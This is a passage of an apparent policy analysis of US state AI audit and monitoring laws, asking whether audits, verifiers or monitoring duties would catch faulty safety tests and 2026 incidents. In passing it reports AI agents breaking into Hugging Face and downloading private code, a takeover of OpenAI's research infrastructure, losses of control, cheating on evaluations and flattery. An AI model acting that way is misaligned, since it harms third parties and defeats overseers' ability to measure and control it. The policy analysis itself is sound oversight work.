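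The share of frauds exposed by auditors, however, rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron scandal, when a new standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud and Sarbanes-Oxley took their appointment out of management's hands. The numbers are small, and the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen had frightened the whole profession, so the new rules may explain only part of the increase. It is still the clearest sign in the study that people who already have access to the records will find more fraud when the law makes them responsible for detecting it.

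## Audits and proposed duties to monitor

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report on their safety tests, but neither requires anyone to check that the tests were right. In 2026, lawmakers and OpenAI put forward several ways to address this. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California passed two laws about AI auditors, though no developer has to hire one. OpenAI asked for compulsory monitoring of models in training, and Governor Newsom released recommendations for licensed testers with access to developers' models.

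An audit can check whether a developer followed its procedures or whether its results are correct. In the invented biology example, the developer ran its test, applied the safeguards its framework prescribed for the faulty 30% score, and published that score. An auditor who checked only the procedure would find that the developer had followed every step.

An auditor might not need to rerun the test to check the result. The software fault cut off at least 28 of the 100 answers mid-sentence, so an auditor who read ten answers at random would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one of them.

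### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Most of its duties come from California and New York law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits apply to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California. A company that first meets those thresholds later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

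According to the law firm Cooley's guide *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an independent third-party auditor must each year judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, assess the developer's internal controls and governance, and identify any material departure from the Act's requirements. The auditor may also recommend improvements.

Much of this is checking whether developers followed procedures. For example, an auditor can easily confirm that a developer published a changed framework on time. The biology developer could pass such an audit while its 30% score was still on its website.

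The review of internal controls is more likely to find the fault. An auditor might ask how the developer knows that its test software works, and learn that nobody reads the transcripts. But if the developer never promised to read them, the auditor could probably only recommend that it start.

Cooley does not mention a right for auditors to see particular records, such as test transcripts, or to use the model itself. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which would normally stop them from approving a claim without enough evidence. But evidence that a test took place does not establish that its score is right.

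The annual schedule also limits what an audit can prevent. The biology developer discovered its own mistake six weeks after release, so an auditor who arrived months later would find both scores in the records. The auditor should report a material departure if the developer had ignored its promise to add stronger safeguards above 50%, but might find no violation if it had added them and quietly changed the score from 30% to 58%.

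The developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also give the report to the state's emergency management agency and the Illinois Attorney General. California officials receive no comparable document.

### California's auditors, whom nobody has to hire

Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods to measure them. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating these organisations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

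An organisation with that expertise could find a wrong biology score, but the law expressly does not require any developer to hire one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers do have a small incentive to take part, because an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

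Each designated organisation must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but it does not have to report what it found at any developer. Legislators could therefore learn how an organisation tests for biological risk without learning that a model failed those tests.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. This definition again favours procedure, so a firm that only reruns the biology test might not be conducting a covered audit.

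Some of AB 1405's rules would still help expose flaws. The auditor must state what it didn't assess and where it lacked access or evidence, so a reader could tell whether it had seen the transcripts. The auditor must also keep the documents that support its results for ten years, which could preserve transcripts that the developer later deletes.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the developer, with no duty to publish it. It protects an auditor's employees if they report that the auditor has broken the registry's rules, but not if they report a faulty test at the developer.

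Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements that legislators will probably add later. That seems the fairest way to judge them, since they set standards for audits before the state requires anyone to buy one.

### OpenAI's request for monitoring

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until Newsom signed it. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI defined such incidents as behaviour that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential data.

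The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition, since the agents broke into its systems and downloaded private code. The incident in which Anthropic's Claude reached a company's live database also fits. The thousands of agents that used DseWiki as a noticeboard probably do not fit, because they were editing a public website. The takeover of OpenAI's own research infrastructure that staff discovered on 5 July does not fit either, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

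A monitoring duty would probably have helped most at Anthropic, which did not look for its earliest break-ins until months after they happened. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert before the attack, but staff let the test continue. A law would also have to cover how staff respond to an alert, perhaps by requiring someone outside the testing team to approve any decision to continue the test.

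The passage Engadget quotes also does not include a duty for developers to tell the state what they find through monitoring. Without one, a developer could discover a break-in while monitoring its agents and keep it to itself. This monitoring would not help in the biology example, because a model whose answers are cut off has not attacked anyone.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and the Legislature does not appear to have acted on it. The Next Web reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 but welcomed the proposal. He thought it useful for a developer to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before it is released.

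### Newsom's November recommendations and the Carnegie report

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside safety evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of their frameworks, CalMatters reported. In response, the Government Operations Agency prepared *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with advice from Cal OES and outside experts. The report is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later.

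The report proposes that the state, rather than each company, set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verification organisations would turn those standards into test procedures and assess models continuously. They would have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency's account. Random Lengths News adds that independent testing would cover training, development and deployment.

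Of the American proposals, only this one clearly includes checking results. In the biology example, a verifier could run its own test before release, get a score of about 57%, and then learn from the developer's transcripts that the 30% score was wrong.

A fault in a standard test can affect every audit that uses it. Much of the industry used SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI reported how many of its problems were faulty. If every verifier ran the same official biology test with the same software, one fault could lower every developer's score, and outsiders would have no results from other tests to compare. To catch such faults, verifiers would need to write some tests independently, or at least read samples of the answers.

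CalMatters lists further recommendations:

- having state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own;
- widening incident reporting and shortening the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours;
- extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

If the wider duty had covered the takeover of OpenAI's research infrastructure, a 48-hour deadline would have required a report by 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its hacking tests and four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Officials could at least have asked why the tests were resuming.

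Extending whistleblower protection to more people would help a contractor who notices the cut-off biology answers, or a tester who has already left. The law would still protect them only if they reported a danger or violation, unless legislators also changed that requirement.

The report also recommends that officials be able to halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. UA.News reports that a halt order would take effect immediately, pending court review, and that Cal OES would investigate afterwards. The investigation might trace the emergency to a faulty test, but only after the emergency had begun.

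None of this is binding without legislation. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will inherit the plan.

Eight days before Newsom released the recommendations, the Carnegie Endowment published its report on carrying out SB 53 and similar laws. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must decide how to triage it. If OpenAI had been required to report all 80-plus losses of control that Attorney General Bonta alleges, Cal OES would have needed a way to pick out the few that called for immediate action.

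Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen the organisations and methods for evaluating AI, and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as a decision the state has yet to make. More detail would have helped settle the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, and better testing methods might have let OpenAI measure the model's long-range autonomy.

### The earlier failures under each proposal

The table considers each proposal as if it had been in force when the failure occurred and had covered the developer.

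| Proposal | Biology test | GPT-5.3-Codex dispute | Breaches of 2026 | Published measurement errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's audit | Only if the auditor reads answers | Probably, but perhaps months later | Perhaps weak controls, not the attacks themselves | A few at most |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Only if the developer hires a verifier to check results | Only if the developer hires an auditor | Unlikely | Unlikely |
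| OpenAI's monitoring duty | No | No | Anthropic's probably; OpenAI's only if staff acted on alerts | No |
| November recommendations | Probably, before release | Probably | Possibly before the attack on Hugging Face | Some |

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is the case best suited to a compliance audit. An auditor could ask for OpenAI's autonomy scores and the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, which the Midas Project could not see. The auditor would also have to decide which reading of the framework was correct, and the phrase "substantially complied" leaves room to excuse one missing safeguard at a company that kept its other promises. Still, the public would get an opinion from someone who had seen the internal evidence.

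To prevent the breaches, an auditor would have had to spot a weakness before any agent exploited it. An auditor who asked whether Anthropic or Irregular was responsible for keeping the test machines offline might have discovered that neither had checked. But an annual visit could easily have come at the wrong time, so continuous assessment would have a better chance.

The published measurement errors are more varied. A verifier present during training might have noticed that Anthropic's scoring system had access to the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview. But GPT-4o's flattery would probably fall outside any audit limited to catastrophic risk. A second tester could not have settled which of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was right, because the tester would have encountered the same cheating and there was no correct number to find. In that case, the most useful rule would require the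 developer to publish all three estimates.

### Cost, competition, independence and secrecy

Monitoring and audits are expensive. OpenAI said that its stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But without such safeguards, other companies may suffer the consequences, as Hugging Face did. Some checks on results are cheap, since an expert would need less than a day to read ten biology answers.

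Running an auditor registry would also cost the state money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the registry. The final law lets the agency charge auditors fees up to its reasonable costs. If 20 auditors registered and split the full cost equally, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which could exclude small non-profit testers. The agency could avoid this by charging less and covering the rest with public money.

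Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for staff and monitoring. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state regulation a year earlier. The Illinois audit largely avoids this problem by applying only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A monitoring duty for every frontier developer would reach smaller companies, but a company that can afford to train a model using more than 10^26 operations can probably afford to monitor it. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

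Auditor independence is a harder problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they could keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Both California laws let developers pay their auditors. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still want to be rehired. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

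If state officials assigned the auditors, a developer could no longer reward a lenient one with repeat business. The state would then have to judge who is competent, and it may have few candidates. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. Experts also move between the organisations that oversee AI and those that build it. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves make it harder to find someone who knows the field and has no ties to the companies, though they do not show bias.

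Developers may also fear that a frank audit will be used against them. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. A company might therefore ask its lawyers to investigate a doubtful test and then refuse to show the auditor the lawyers' findings. Legislators could reduce this risk by giving auditors a right to the original transcripts and scores, which exist independently of any lawyer's review.

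### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

A federal law could override all these state measures, but Congress does not appear to have passed one as of December 2026. The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked in August, and in November Newsom still presented California's plan as a response to the lack of federal rules. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws cannot by itself repeal a state statute. No court appears to have blocked SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act.

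Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had tried less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois Act. OpenAI now hopes that states will adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects an opportunity for one in early 2027, when a new Congress arrives.

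The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The effect on evaluation flaws of a federal law that required only transparency would depend on whether it let states require audits as well. If it barred them from doing so, it could cancel Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place in 2028.
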